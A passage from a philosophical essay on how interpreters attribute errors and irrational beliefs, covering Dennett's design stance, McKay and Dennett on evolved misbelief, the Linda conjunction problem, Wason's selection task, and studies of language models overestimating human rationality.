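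An ideal standard is more plausibly necessary when the interpreter wants to call something an error. In *Delusions and Madmen*, Smithies, Lennon and Samuels accept that anyone who has beliefs *ought* to hold them rationally, but reject the claim that anyone who has beliefs must *in fact* be rational to some extent. This distinction also explains why the chess tolerance rule is absurd while the coach's note is not. The rules apply in full to a player who breaks them in every game, and the coach can still describe how he breaks them.

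In the same way, the pupil ought to write 327, even if her method will never produce it. The teacher needs the correct rules of subtraction to mark her answer wrong, and a description of her method to predict that answer. Neither task requires the general theory of rationality that Stich doubted anyone could supply.

Rationality may also help explain how she acquired the method. VanLehn (1985), in *Arithmetic Procedures are Induced from Examples*, argues that pupils work out arithmetic procedures from examples more than from the teacher's explanation. In sums that need no borrowing, the top digit is never smaller than the bottom one, so "take the bottom digit from the top" and "take the smaller digit from the larger" give the same answer. A pupil who had seen only such sums could sensibly have settled on either rule. This would explain why she has this bug and not some stranger one, but not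 why she kept it after the class had learned to borrow.

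## Explaining error by design: faults, trade-offs and useful false beliefs

The teacher can predict 473 without knowing why the pupil still avoids borrowing. To find out why, she has to ask how the pupil learned subtraction and what the pupil does with each column of digits. These are questions about design, which in a person is whatever natural selection and learning have built. From the answers she can often tell where else the same error will occur. But to call something a fault in a design, we have to know what the design is for, and this can be hard to settle for anything that evolved.

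### When to change stance

Dennett gave two reasons in 1971 for moving from the intentional stance to the design stance. The familiar one is that exceptions accumulate until prediction becomes "cumbersome" and the interpreter drops the assumption of rationality. The other applies even to a subject who never makes a mistake. A psychologist who says that the eye sends the brain a message assumes that something in the brain is clever enough to read it. Dennett calls this taking out a loan of intelligence. Unless the psychologist goes on to describe a mechanism that does the reading without being clever itself, the explanation takes for granted the intelligence it was supposed to explain.

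When to move to the design stance therefore depends on what the interpreter wants to know. The teacher needs only one exception to predict the pupil's answers, and can otherwise treat her as a sensible child. A researcher who wants to know why children avoid borrowing has to study the design straight away. An interpreter who only wants to predict has good reason to move once a description of the mechanism would be shorter than the list of exceptions, or would predict with fewer failures.

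Dennett also held that people can predict malfunctions only from the physical stance. McCarthy disagreed in *Comments on Dennett's True Believers*. Someone who notices that an alarm clock runs slow can predict when it will ring without knowing whether it contains gears or transistors. If it loses five minutes an hour and its owner sets it correctly at 11 p.m., a 7 a.m. alarm will ring at about 7.44. McCarthy thought that human malfunctions are often similarly predictable, as the result of false beliefs or "stubborn pursuit of subgoals that contradict main goals." The commuter may have such a subgoal if, wanting an easy start to the weekend, she won't leave on a Friday until she has washed up the breakfast things. If so, we can expect her to catch the train when somebody else washes up.

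McCarthy is right that these predictions need no physics. The clock's owner can still rely on the rest of its design despite one known fault, and does so in expecting the alarm to go off when the hands reach seven. Dennett could answer that the owner is merely extending a pattern, as the commuter's neighbour does, but that would leave out the owner's reliance on the design.

McCarthy also suggested that the intentional stance might be an example of the design stance, since intentional systems couldn't achieve their goals with the information and computing power they have unless they were organised that way. On this view, an interpreter who describes a defect is adding detail to an account of the design that at first assumed only that it works well. This seems to describe what the teacher does better than Dennett's view, in which she switches from one kind of explanation to another.

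The philosopher Ruth Millikan's *Reading Mother Nature's Mind* also treats the design stance as more basic than the intentional stance. She points out that the phrase "design stance" covers two kinds of knowledge, what a thing is for and how it works. Someone who knows only that the object on the ceiling is a smoke alarm can predict that it will sound when smoke reaches it. But someone who knows only that engineers built a computer to win at chess can't safely predict that it will win without knowing something about how it plays. An interpreter who knows what a thing is for can recognise its errors, but usually needs some knowledge of how it works to predict them.

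### Breakdowns and limits

Dennett later studied false beliefs from this angle with the psychologist Ryan McKay. In *The Evolution of Misbelief*, McKay and Dennett (2009) call any false belief a "misbelief" and divide misbeliefs into those that come from a breakdown in the belief-forming system and those the system produces while working normally.

They explain the difference with two imaginary watches. An expensive Bolex that loses ten seconds a day is faulty if its maker promised better. A cheap Schmasio that loses a minute a day, within the limits its maker stated, is working properly, although it keeps worse time. Similarly, a program that solves physics problems by Newton's laws may give a wrong answer about a falling apple because of a glitch, or a wrong answer about an apple moving near the speed of light while running perfectly. The second answer is a malfunction only if the programmer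 intended the program to handle such problems.

No manufacturer's warranty states what an evolved organ is supposed to do, so McKay and Dennett borrow a standard from Millikan's earlier work, which identifies an organ's function by what it did in the past that helped it to persist. An immune system that attacks a transplanted heart may kill the patient, but it is working normally, because attacking foreign matter protected the patient's ancestors, who never had transplants. The standard doesn't depend on how common a failing is, so short sight is a breakdown even in populations where 70 to 90 per cent of people have it. By contrast, people's eyes are working normally when a straight stick looks bent in water.

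A rare delusion called *mirrored-self misidentification* illustrates a breakdown. People with it fail to recognise their own reflection and may think that a stranger is following them. Researchers who studied two such patients found that one had trouble processing faces and the other no longer understood how mirrors work. Other people have one of these problems without the delusion, so the researchers proposed that the first fault explains only what the belief is about, and that patients keep the belief because of a second fault, in the ability to reject highly implausible explanations.

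An interpreter may be wrong to call all delusions beliefs. People who say that an impostor has replaced a loved one rarely report the loved one missing, so attributing the belief to them predicts less of their behavior than it should.

McKay and Dennett concede that breakdown and normal working overlap, and they leave open how tired someone must be before a lapse counts as a breakdown. The pupil is a clearer case. If she learned her rule from sums that never needed borrowing, her learning worked normally, and her systematic error came from misleading examples rather than a breakdown.

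### A sound policy that is usually wrong

Suppose an animal hears a rustle in the grass, and one rustle in ten comes from a predator. If the animal stays and there is a predator, it loses 100 units of whatever measures its chances of surviving and breeding. If it flees and there is no predator, it wastes some effort and loses 1 unit. To keep the sums simple, fleeing from a real predator costs nothing. If *p* is the probability of a predator, staying has an expected cost of 100*p* and fleeing has an expected cost of 1 − *p*. Fleeing is therefore better when

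100*p* > 1 − *p*, or *p* > 1/101, which is just under 1 per cent.

When a rustle has a 10 per cent chance of signalling danger, the animal should flee, because it loses 0.9 units on average by fleeing and 10 by staying. Over a hundred such rustles it will flee every time, and ninety of those alarms will be false. An animal that never fled would be right ninety times, but it would lose 1,000 units, compared with 90 for the animal that always fled.

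Better hearing might not reduce the false alarms. Suppose the animal can tell faint rustles from loud ones, that each kind makes up half the total, and that the chance of a predator is 2 per cent for faint rustles and 18 per cent for loud ones. Both chances exceed the threshold, so the animal should still flee every time, and 49 out of 50 flights from faint rustles will be unnecessary. It would show a large systematic error if scored on detecting predators, but none if scored on the consequences of its choices.

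*Error management theory* generalises this example. It holds that where one kind of mistake regularly does more harm than another, natural selection should favour a bias towards the less harmful one. The psychologists Martie Haselton and David Buss used the theory to explain why men tend to overestimate women's sexual interest. An ancestral man who courted an uninterested woman wasted some time, but one who failed to notice a woman's interest could have one child fewer as a result.

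McKay and Dennett object that such biases need not involve false beliefs. People look before crossing a road even when they are almost sure that no car is coming. They believe only that a car *might* be coming, which is true, and they act cautiously because looking takes little effort. If they had to bet their lives on whether a car was coming, either mistake would be fatal, and they might well bet that there wasn't one.

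Changing the stakes is also a good test for the animal. If there is food beside it, fleeing for no reason loses it 20 units, and the threshold for fleeing rises to 20/120, or about 17 per cent. An animal that correctly puts the danger at 10 per cent should now stay and eat, while one that falsely puts it at 50 per cent should still run. But an animal that runs may just have a fixed habit of running from rustles, without estimating the danger. Before attributing a false belief to it, an interpreter would want to see the belief affect something else, such as whether the animal keeps its young away from the grass.

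People also have automatic reactions that fall short of beliefs. Someone may tremble on the glass walkway over the Grand Canyon without believing that she is in danger. The philosopher Tamar Gendler calls such a state an *alief*. It affects behaviour directly, without needing a desire, so an interpreter can predict the trembling without calling the woman irrational or misinformed.

The commuter's error can't be justified as a way of avoiding a worse one. Missing the train is worse for her than waiting ten minutes on the platform, so a sensible bias would make her arrive too early.

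### False beliefs that are useful in themselves

McKay and Dennett were looking for false beliefs that are themselves useful, which are rarer than useful biases. A smoke detector that errs towards false alarms is better than one that misses fires, but the false alarms are a side effect. A detector that caught every fire without false alarms would be better still.

Useful false beliefs are probably rare because people learn to correct for regular errors. McKay and Dennett imagine an alarm clock that sets itself ten minutes ahead during the night to give its owner extra time. The trick stops working once the owner notices and subtracts the ten minutes. Similarly, people who wear lenses that invert what they see make mistakes at first but adjust within days. A regular falsehood persists only if the believer can't check it or can't adjust to it, so anyone who proposes a useful false belief has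 to explain why experience doesn't correct it.

One candidate for a useful false belief is a belief that protects someone in a crisis. McKay and Dennett ask whether the mind has something like a shear pin, a metal pin in a boat's engine that breaks when the propeller hits a log, which saves the more expensive parts. The mental equivalent would normally stop people from believing what they would like to believe, but would give way under extreme stress. They describe a musician left quadriplegic by a car accident. His partner had cut off all contact and begun another relationship, but he became convinced she was still faithful to him. His doctor thought the delusion protected him from overwhelming loss.

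They don't count this as a clear success. The man had severe head injuries, so his delusion may have been an ordinary breakdown, and what makes someone happier doesn't necessarily help him have descendants. In a remark they quote in their reply to critics, Millikan added that even if such shear pins exist, it doesn't follow that working badly is useful, since it may sometimes be best for a system to shut down.

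They also reject or set aside several other candidates:

- **Self-deception.** The biologist Robert Trivers proposed that people deceive themselves in order to deceive others more convincingly. McKay and Dennett knew of no direct evidence for this. In a preliminary study by McKay and two colleagues, strangers met briefly and then played a game of trust. They were less likely to choose high self-deceivers as partners when the stakes were doubled.
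- **Belief in supernatural punishment.** Fear of a watching god might stop people from cheating and so protect their reputations. In one experiment, students cheated less after hearing that someone had seen a ghost in the testing room. The experimenters didn't record whether the students believed in ghosts, so the effect may have come from an alief.
- **Placebos.** A sham treatment can help a patient recover. The psychologist Nicholas Humphrey suggests that the body saves its costly defences until there are signs of help, such as a doctor. Those signs were usually reliable in the past, so a placebo tricks a system that evolved to respond to true information.

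The only candidates left after the review are *positive illusions*, which are unrealistically favourable beliefs about oneself, one's prospects or the people one loves. In one study, 95 per cent of people rated their partners above the average partner in intelligence, attractiveness, warmth and humour. In another, 86 per cent of parents said their children had more good qualities than the average child. McKay and Dennett suggest that such beliefs help to keep couples together and children cared for. The beliefs would help just as much if they were true, so the evolved trait is a tendency to hold them without good grounds.

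Their best evidence concerns health. In a study of men with AIDS in the late 1980s, when the illness was usually fatal, those who scored high on realistic acceptance of death typically died nine months earlier than those who scored low. The difference remained after the researchers adjusted for age, symptoms and the men's own reports of their health. Some of the men may still have sensed a decline that those measures missed, so the study doesn't firmly establish that hope prolonged anyone's life.

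If McKay and Dennett are right about these men, Dennett's rule for attributing beliefs has an exception. An interpreter who asked what the men ought to believe would expect them to accept that they were seriously ill, because they had been told so and few facts mattered more to them. Some didn't accept it, even though their minds were working normally on McKay and Dennett's account.

### Objections from both sides

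Some commentators thought that McKay and Dennett had accepted too much. Millikan (2010), in *It is likely misbelief never has a function*, questioned whether even positive illusions qualify. An error can be common and useful without being common *because* it is useful. The objection is serious because evidence that optimism helps patients now doesn't show that natural selection favoured it.

Other critics pointed out that researchers have found positive illusions more reliably in Western societies than elsewhere. McKay and Dennett, in *Our Evolving Beliefs About Evolved Misbelief*, replied that people can inherit useful false beliefs through culture as well as genes, so the beliefs may vary between societies. They may be right, but their reply makes the claim harder to test, because both a universal illusion and a purely Western one would fit it.

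Keith Frankish suggested that positive illusions might be policies that people choose. A patient may decide to act as though he will recover without believing it. McKay and Dennett agreed that a mere policy wouldn't count as a false belief, and they thought the experiment Frankish sketched was well worth pursuing.

There is also the statistical objection that most people can be better than average. If nine drivers have one accident each and a tenth has eleven, the average is two, and nine of the ten are better than average. Cokely and Feltz made this general point about driving, although they thought useful false beliefs were much more widespread than McKay and Dennett allowed. McKay and Dennett answered that people also overrate themselves on traits where the scores aren't lopsided.

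Wilson and Lynn (2010) also thought that people rely heavily on useful false beliefs, but considered positive illusions a weak example. Haselton and Buss argued that even if natural selection could have produced cautious behaviour without false beliefs, it may not have done so. McKay and Dennett accepted that only evidence could settle this.

Zawidzki, in *Adaptive self-directed misbeliefs* (2010), proposed another kind of useful error. People often explain their own behaviour using categories learned from their culture, and then act to fit the explanation. For example, a man who wrongly thinks he is plain-spoken may start to speak plainly, and his friends will find him easier to understand. If so, an interpreter can sometimes predict what someone will do from a self-description that was false when he adopted it.

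Schloss and Murray (2010) disputed the presumption that true beliefs are generally useful. They argued that harmful false beliefs may escape natural selection, that harmless ones may be common, and that a creature could get by with beliefs that track the world without describing it truly. They illustrated the last point with a robot whose false concepts keep it safe. McKay and Dennett replied that what the robot's internal states mean depends on how they connect with each other and with the world. If a state labelled "street" occurs at cliffs and makes the robot turn away, the state means "cliff" and has merely been mislabelled.

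This answers the robot example well, but it doesn't show that harmless or slightly harmful false beliefs are rare. It supports McKay and Dennett's more modest conclusion that a false belief can be useful only against a broad background of true ones. An interpreter can rely on that conclusion even if Stich is right that evolution doesn't guarantee sound reasoning.

### What the frog gets wrong

A frog catches flies by flicking its tongue at small, dark, moving things. If someone tosses a lead pellet past it, the frog will swallow that too. The frog seems to have made a mistake, but it is hard to say exactly what it was. If the signal from its eye means "fly", the signal was false. If it means "small dark thing moving", the signal was true and the error came later, when the brain treated the thing as food. An interpreter could even say that the signal means "anything that sets it off", and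 then the frog can never be wrong.

In *Evolution, Error and Intentionality*, Dennett (1988) compares the frog to a vending machine that accepts American quarters. The machine makes a mistake if it accepts a Panamanian quarter-balboa, a coin of the same size, weight and metal. But if a soft-drink company in Panama chooses the machine because it accepts balboas, then accepting a balboa is correct and accepting an American quarter is a mistake, although nothing inside the machine has changed. Whether the machine has made a mistake therefore depends on what people have chosen it to do.

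In the frog's case, natural selection takes the place of the company, but it has no intentions to consult. Dennett thinks an interpreter should ask what a detector does for the animal in its normal surroundings. Many animals have nerve circuits that respond to patterns with matching left and right halves. In nature, such a pattern is almost always another animal facing the viewer, so the circuit is useful as a warning that something is looking, and a response to the front of a church is a false alarm. But Dennett thinks no further fact settles whether the circuit detects only predators, or predators, rivals and mates. He holds that "there is no fact of the matter" when the evidence supports two accounts of a function equally well.

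Millikan thinks that the history of selection settles much more than this. Frogs that flicked their tongues at the right moment left descendants because they caught food, and the food's darkness played no direct part in how it helped them. She therefore rejects "small dark thing" as the meaning of the signal. She accepts that history doesn't settle whether the signal means "fly", "food" or some description of the proteins that nourish frogs, but she thinks this vagueness doesn't extend to the rest of an animal's mental states. She also warns against confusing missing evidence with a missing fact, because a trait spread for a reason even if nobody ever learns what it was.

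Dennett and Millikan largely agree about the frog, since both can call swallowing the pellet a mistake and neither expects an exact translation of the signal. They differ more about people. When someone seems to hold contradictory beliefs, Dennett says there may be no fact about what she believes, while Millikan looks for where normal conditions failed. For example, someone who has unknowingly met identical twins may have one muddled thought about two men. That thought has no definite subject, but her thoughts about everyone else are unaffected.

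The philosopher Fred Dretske looked instead to the individual's own learning history. On his account, an internal state acquires a definite function as the creature learns from repeated experience, and only then can it misrepresent things. This might suit the pupil, who learned her rule, and it raises a question about language models, whose design comes largely from training. Jerry Fodor objected that there is no clear point at which learning a state's function ends and misusing the state begins. Dretske's account also implies that nothing innate can have this kind of meaning, which he accepted. Dennett replied with the example of the cuckoo chick, which hatches and pushes the other eggs out of the nest. It has learned nothing, yet its behaviour has an obvious purpose, and a chick that pushed out a stone would have made a mistake.

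Millikan also considers the chess program that brings its queen out early. She says that if this follows logically from its instructions, its designer did design it to do this, even though nobody chose that feature separately. On Cummins's sketch it does follow, so the program is working as designed, though the early queen move is still an error if the goal is to win.

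## Testing the attributions on human reasoning errors

The commuter and the pupil are invented examples, so we can stipulate what they know and how they reason. With real people an interpreter has to find this out, usually by changing the question and seeing whether the error goes away. Psychologists have done this in detail for two errors, one about probability and one about logic.

### The Linda problem

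The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman (1983), in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, described a woman called Linda to students at the University of British Columbia. She is 31, single, outspoken and very bright. She studied philosophy, cared deeply about discrimination and social justice, and took part in anti-nuclear demonstrations. Tversky and Kahneman asked 142 students which was more probable: that Linda is a bank teller, or that she is a bank teller and is active in the feminist movement. Eighty-five per cent chose the second option.

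That answer can't be right, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. For any two statements A and B,

*P*(A and B) ≤ *P*(B).

If 50 out of 1,000 women like Linda are bank tellers, and 45 of those are feminists, the probability that Linda is a bank teller is 5 per cent and the probability that she is a feminist bank teller is 4.5 per cent. People who rank the second as more probable make what psychologists call the conjunction error.

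Tversky and Kahneman think people answer by judging how closely Linda resembles a typical member of each group, a shortcut they call *representativeness*. In a version with eight statements about Linda, one group's average ranking by probability was almost identical to another group's ranking by resemblance (correlation 0.98). Training in statistics made no difference in that version, and 85 per cent of doctoral students in decision science made the error. But when people were told only that Linda was a 31-year-old woman, almost everyone ranked the statements correctly.

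An interpreter who follows Dennett's order of revision tries two explanations before finding fault with the students' reasoning. The students may have misread the question, or they may have wanted to do something other than rank probabilities. If neither explanation works, they may have relied on a shortcut that works well elsewhere, or they may reason badly about probability.

### Misreadings and other goals

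Anyone who misread "bank teller", printed next to "feminist bank teller", most likely took it to mean a bank teller who isn't a feminist. Their answer was sensible on that reading. Tversky and Kahneman tested this by asking other students to rate each statement separately on a nine-point scale, so that the students had less reason to contrast the two. They also tried rewording the statement to rule out the misreading and asking for a bet.

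| Version of the Linda question | Made the error |
|---|---|
| Choose the more probable statement | 85% |
| Rate each statement from 1 to 9 | 82% |
| Rate each, with "bank teller whether or not she is active in the feminist movement" | 57% |
| Choose which statement to bet on for $10 | 56% |
| Rate each statement (graduate students who had taken statistics courses) | 36% |

The misreading may explain some of the errors, but more than half the students still erred when the wording ruled out that misreading. An experiment with doctors tested the misreading more directly. They ranked, by likelihood, the symptoms that a woman with a blood clot in her lung might have. Shortness of breath is typical, but partial paralysis is not. Across five problems of this kind, an average of 91 per cent ranked a combination like "shortness of breath and partial paralysis" as more likely than the unlikely symptom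 alone. The psychologists then asked 62 of the doctors whether they had taken each symptom to be the patient's only one, and 60 said they hadn't.

The word "and" is also ambiguous, since "friends and colleagues" can mean everyone in either group. The psychologist Ralph Hertwig thought this explained much of the error. He and Kahneman tested the idea together in 2001, with Barbara Mellers as arbiter, and got mixed results. Chandrashekar, Cheng and colleagues repeated the test with 1,032 people in *Frequency estimation and semantic ambiguity do not eliminate conjunction bias* (2021), asking how many of 100 people like Linda fitted a description. The average answer was 10 for "bank tellers", 19 for "bank tellers and feminists" and 20 for "bank tellers and are feminists". The last wording is much harder to read as meaning everyone in either group, but it didn't reduce the error, so the ambiguity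 of "and" doesn't seem to be the cause.

In this experiment each participant saw only one of the descriptions, so nobody contradicted themselves. *Why the Conjunction Effect Is Rarely a Fallacy* points out that participants don't know what Linda is like now, whereas the experimenters might. A participant could therefore take the mention of feminism as a clue about her. That might explain a difference between groups who read different questions, but it can't justify rating "feminist bank teller" as more likely than "bank teller" when both are shown together, because no clue can make Linda more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller.

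Perhaps the students were trying to be informative. If a friend asks what Linda is up to these days, "she's a feminist bank teller" is a better guess than "she's a bank teller", because it says more and is only slightly less likely to be true. Tversky and Kahneman accept that this is a reasonable way to choose what to say. But being informative doesn't help someone win a $10 bet, and 56 per cent still bet on the wrong statement.

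They also devised a bet that used neither "probable" nor "and". A die has four green faces and two red ones, and the player wins $25 if a chosen sequence turns up in 20 rolls. One option is red-green-red-red-red. Another is the same sequence with an extra green at the front, so it can't turn up unless the shorter one does too. The shorter sequence has about a 12.5 per cent chance of turning up and the longer about 8 per cent, so anyone who picks the longer one gives up about $1.10 on average. Of the 125 students who played for real money, 65 per cent picked the longer one. It has a higher proportion of greens, so it looks more like what the die should produce. This is strong evidence for the shortcut, because the students had no ambiguous words to misread and a clear reason to get the answer right.

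### When a shortcut becomes bad reasoning

A shortcut may be sensible in general, according to the resource-rational view, but someone may still reason badly by relying on it after seeing a better argument. An experimenter can test whether people do this by showing them the better argument. When 88 students read two arguments about the die, 76 per cent accepted the correct one, that the shorter sequence must appear whenever the longer one does. Most of the students who bet on the longer sequence had probably not noticed this.

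The correct argument was much less persuasive in the Linda problem. Of 58 students who read it alongside the argument that Linda resembles a feminist more than a bank teller, 65 per cent found the resemblance argument more convincing. These students had just read an explanation of the rule, so they weren't avoiding the effort of working it out, and it is fair to say that they reasoned badly.

Dennett had stressed that people in such experiments often defend their answers, but most of the untrained students whom Tversky and Kahneman interviewed didn't. One accepted the rule and said, "I thought you only asked for my opinion." A group of doctors were mostly surprised and dismayed to learn of their errors. Tversky and Kahneman use this reaction to distinguish a fallacy from a misunderstanding. People who commit a fallacy tend to agree that they made a real error and should have known better,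 while people who misunderstood the question say they knew the answer all along.

The error is also much less common when people can picture the groups involved. Students were asked what percentage of men in a health survey had had a heart attack, and what percentage were over 55 *and* had had one. Sixty-five per cent gave the second group the higher figure. Only 25 per cent did so when asked how many of 100 men fell into each group, and only 11 per cent when they first estimated how many were over 55. These students had no special training, so most people evidently can apply the rule when the question makes it easy to see.

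If people made the error only because they lacked some ability, the youngest children should do worst. In their review of earlier research in *Probability errors in adults' and children's decision-making*, Marshall and Meins (2026) report that children judging what people are like made the error at chance level until about age ten, and that a description of the person made no difference to their answers. Older children were misled by the description in the same way as adults. This suggests that people learn the shortcut as they grow up.

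But resemblance to a stereotype can't explain every conjunction error. In one game, a single player has to draw a blue chip from a bag with two blue chips and eight red ones. A rival team has one player with an identical bag and another with eight blue chips and two red, and both must draw blue. The single player has a 20 per cent chance of winning and the team has 0.2 × 0.8, or 16 per cent. In an earlier study that Marshall and Meins describe, 29 per cent of adults backed the team. In their own experiments, adults who made errors in this game tended to make conjunction errors about people too. Thinking aloud reduced the errors about people but not the errors about chips, so the two kinds of error probably share only part of their cause.

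An interpreter might say that people average the two probabilities instead of multiplying them, which *The role of ANS acuity and numeracy* proposes as one mechanism. This fits Chandrashekar and colleagues' results for Linda, where the average estimate for feminist bank tellers was 19, between 10 for bank tellers and 58 for feminists. It doesn't fit their results for James, a rebellious college dropout with a musician for a father and a painter for a mother. The average estimates for him were 36 for artists, 18 for Republicans and 15 for both together, and 15 can't be an average of 36 and 18 because it is lower than both. The conjunction error didn't appear for James, perhaps because a Republican artist with his background seemed too odd a combination. "People make the conjunction error" is therefore too general to describe how they reason.

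### Wason's four cards

The second error comes from the psychologist Peter Wason's *selection task*. Stich (1985), in *Could Man Be an Irrational Animal?*, describes a version with four cards, each with one half masked:

- Card (a) shows a circle on the left.
- Card (b) shows no circle on the left.
- Card (c) shows a circle on the right.
- Card (d) shows no circle on the right.

The rule is that any card with a circle on its left half also has one on its right half. The question is which hidden halves a person needs to see to decide whether the rule is true of these four cards.

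The answer is (a) and (d), because only these cards could have a circle on the left and none on the right. Five of 128 university students got it right. The most common answers were "(a) and (c)" and "(a) alone".

Misreading the rule doesn't explain these answers. Someone who thought it also worked in reverse, so that a circle on the right required one on the left, would need to see all four cards. Someone who thought it worked only in reverse would need (b) and (c). Perhaps the students were looking for cards that fit the rule. That is often a good policy, since the best way to check whether ravens are black is to look at ravens, not at everything that isn't black. But that reason doesn't apply here, because there are only four cards and (d) is as easy to check as (c).

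The best evidence that the students hadn't misread the rule came when experimenters removed the masks from cards (a) and (d), revealing a circle under each. Many students agreed that card (d) made the rule false but still insisted that they had needed to see only card (a). They understood the rule well enough to recognise an exception, but didn't conclude that they should have looked for one under card (d). Stich cites these students as evidence against the hard line, because they clearly believe something unreasonable about the cards and will argue for it.

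A change of subject can make the task easy. In one experiment the rule was that a sealed envelope must have a fivepenny stamp, and 22 out of 24 people correctly chose to check the sealed envelope and the one with the wrong stamp. The psychologists Richard Griggs and James Cox later found that the postal rule didn't help American students, who had no experience of it, but a rule about the legal drinking age did. So people who succeed with envelopes may not be using a general rule of logic. They resemble Dennett's gardener, who reasons well about frost and badly about his bank account. An interpreter can predict their answers much better from what they are familiar with than from the question's logical form.

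### Could an experiment show that people are irrational?

The philosopher Jonathan Cohen, who compared reasoning with grammar, argued that no such experiment could show people to be irrational. In *Can Human Irrationality Be Experimentally Demonstrated?* (1981), he noted that the students who do badly in these studies go on to run the institutions of modern civilisation. Stich sets out Cohen's main argument, which is about where the standards of good reasoning come from.

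A theorist of how people ought to reason has to start from intuitions about particular cases, such as the intuition that one conclusion follows and another doesn't. The theorist then looks for the simplest principles that fit most of these intuitions and sets aside the few that don't fit. A psychologist describing people's basic ability to reason, which Cohen calls their *competence*, uses the same evidence in the same way, so Cohen thinks the two must arrive at the same principles. People's competence therefore matches the correct standards by definition, and any mistakes must come from interference, such as inattention or a poor memory. If an experiment seemed to reveal a different competence, it would only give the theorist a reason to revise the standards.

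Stich replies that people may differ in their competence at reasoning, just as French and English speakers differ in their competence at grammar. Cohen would then have several sets of standards and no way to choose between them. He could say that each person's own standards are right for that person, but then people whose basic way of reasoning was stupid could never be wrong to use it. He could instead say that the majority is right, but most people ignore *regression to the mean*, the tendency for an extreme result to be followed by a more ordinary one, and statisticians don't conclude from this that ignoring it is correct.

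The reply succeeds if people's competences differ, which Stich thinks the experiments make very plausible. But Cohen's argument has a flaw even if everyone reasons in the same way. The theorist and the psychologist needn't arrive at the same principles, because they have different reasons for setting an intuition aside. The theorist can dismiss the intuition about Linda because it conflicts with a rule that people also accept, but the psychologist has to account for it, because 85 per cent of the students shared it and a description of how people reason must cover what they regularly do.

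Cohen could still say that the error is interference with a sound competence. This changes very little for an interpreter, because the interference would itself be systematic, and the interpreter would have to describe it to predict the next error. It is also hard to see what is interfering in another experiment Stich reports. People tried to tell real suicide notes from fake ones and were told that they had done well or badly. The experimenters then revealed that they had decided on this feedback in advance, and showed each person the instruction sheet. Those who had been told they did well still rated their ability much more highly than those who had been told they did badly, although they had all paid attention and could remember what they had just learned.

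Stich suggests that people criticise an inference by comparing it with the principles that experts in that kind of reasoning accept after reflection. This describes fairly well how people come to accept regression to the mean. It is less convincing as an account of what makes an inference good, because experts can be wrong and somebody has to decide who the experts are. Most of the students accept the conjunction rule without relying on experts when they hear it stated in general terms, so they can see by their own standards that their answer about Linda is mistaken.

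### What observers expect of other people

The results surprised Tversky and Kahneman, who had expected even untrained students to notice when "feminist bank teller" and "bank teller" were in the same list, and to apply the conjunction rule. Other research suggests that most people have similarly high expectations of one another from a very early age.

In 1995 the psychologist György Gergely and three colleagues reported an experiment with twelve-month-old infants, in a paper whose title included the phrase "intentional stance". The infants watched a film in which a small circle repeatedly jumped over a barrier to reach a larger one. The experimenters then removed the barrier. Infants looked longer when the circle kept jumping than when it went straight across, although they had already seen it jump. Infants generally look longer at what they don't expect, so these infants seem to have expected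 the circle to take the shortest available route, though this doesn't show that they attributed beliefs to it.

Psychologists model the same expectation in adults as *inverse planning*. They assume that an observer has a rough idea of how people turn desires into choices, and works backwards from a choice to the desire. A typical model extends the formula for the child and the two boxes of sweets to any number of options, so people usually, but not always, choose what they value most. The observer then infers their values from the choice using Bayes' rule, which determines how far to revise a belief given the evidence.

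*Large Language Models Assume People Are More Rational Than We Really Are* (Liu, Geng and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment by Jern and colleagues on how people infer preferences from choices. Participants saw 47 choices between sets of sweets and ranked them by how strongly each suggested that the chooser liked a particular sweet. For example, giving up two other sweets to get it is good evidence, but taking it when nothing else is available is no evidence. The participants' rankings correlated at 0.98 with those of the rational models. When the choices were between electric shocks, the correlations were 0.90 and 0.93 for the two best models.

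Nothing about these choices suggested a mistake, so the experiment shows that people assume others are roughly rational when they have no reason to think otherwise, not that people can't understand errors. In 2021 Arwa Alanqary and colleagues asked people to infer the goals of agents that sometimes failed while collecting locked-up gems or stacking blocks in puzzles. A model that allowed for confused goals, short-sighted plans and clumsy actions matched people's inferences better than models in which the agents were nearly optimal.

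People are less good at predicting how far others will depart from a rational standard. Liu and colleagues cite research by Faro and Rottenstreich in which people predicted each other's choices between gambles. They correctly predicted when others would avoid risk or seek it, but underestimated how strong these tendencies were.

Liu and colleagues tested whether language models do the same. They used records of people's choices in 9,831 problems, each offering two gambles, such as a certain $5 and a 50 per cent chance of $10. When asked to reason step by step and predict what a person would choose, OpenAI's GPT-4o nearly always picked the gamble with the higher average payoff. Its predictions correlated with that rule at 0.94, while people's actual choices correlated with it at only 0.48. When Liu and colleagues asked it to predict the choices of monkeys, its answers were closer to what the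 people had chosen.

"More rational" is a slightly misleading description of this result. Someone who prefers $5 for certain to an even chance of $11 gives up 50 cents on average, but may sensibly value the certainty. The models overestimated how closely people follow average payoffs. On the task with the sweets and shocks, the models made much the same inferences as people, and GPT-4o's rankings for the sweets correlated at 0.97 with human rankings. Liu and colleagues suggest that models seem human partly because they behave as people expect others to behave. They didn't ask people to predict choices between the same gambles, so we can't tell whether the models' predictions were worse than a human observer's.

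Later studies mostly examined what models choose for themselves. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) reports that reasoning models maximise expected gains unless instructed otherwise. Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026) found that larger and more advanced models gave more human-like answers to questions about preferences, but often gave rational answers to questions about beliefs. Neither result shows whether newer models still predict that people will choose more rationally than they do. Liu and colleagues note that training on records of real choices does help, citing earlier work that used the gambling data to train a language model to predict people's choices. An interpreter who expects people to be more rational than they are can similarly correct that expectation by studying how people actually choose.

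### Ordinary practice and what belief is

These experiments support Dennett's description of where interpreters begin, since both infants and adults expect others to act sensibly. They count against the hard line as a description of what interpreters do next, because psychologists, and often the people they study, describe the errors in terms of what someone believed and failed to infer. Such descriptions can also predict new errors, as the soft line implies. Before the die experiment, Tversky and Kahneman had reason to expect that students would prefer the longer sequence, because 88 per cent of another group had ranked it as the most representative of the die. The teacher made the same kind of prediction with 473.

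A defender of the hard line could accept all this and say that ordinary practice is mistaken. People's habits of attribution aren't always reliable, as their predictions about gambles show. Even if everyone attributes irrational beliefs, the attributions may be only a convenient way of talking about how people's minds work. To rule that out, we need an argument about what a belief is, such as Stich's argument that ordinary explanation would collapse without irrational beliefs, and not just a count of how often people attribute them.

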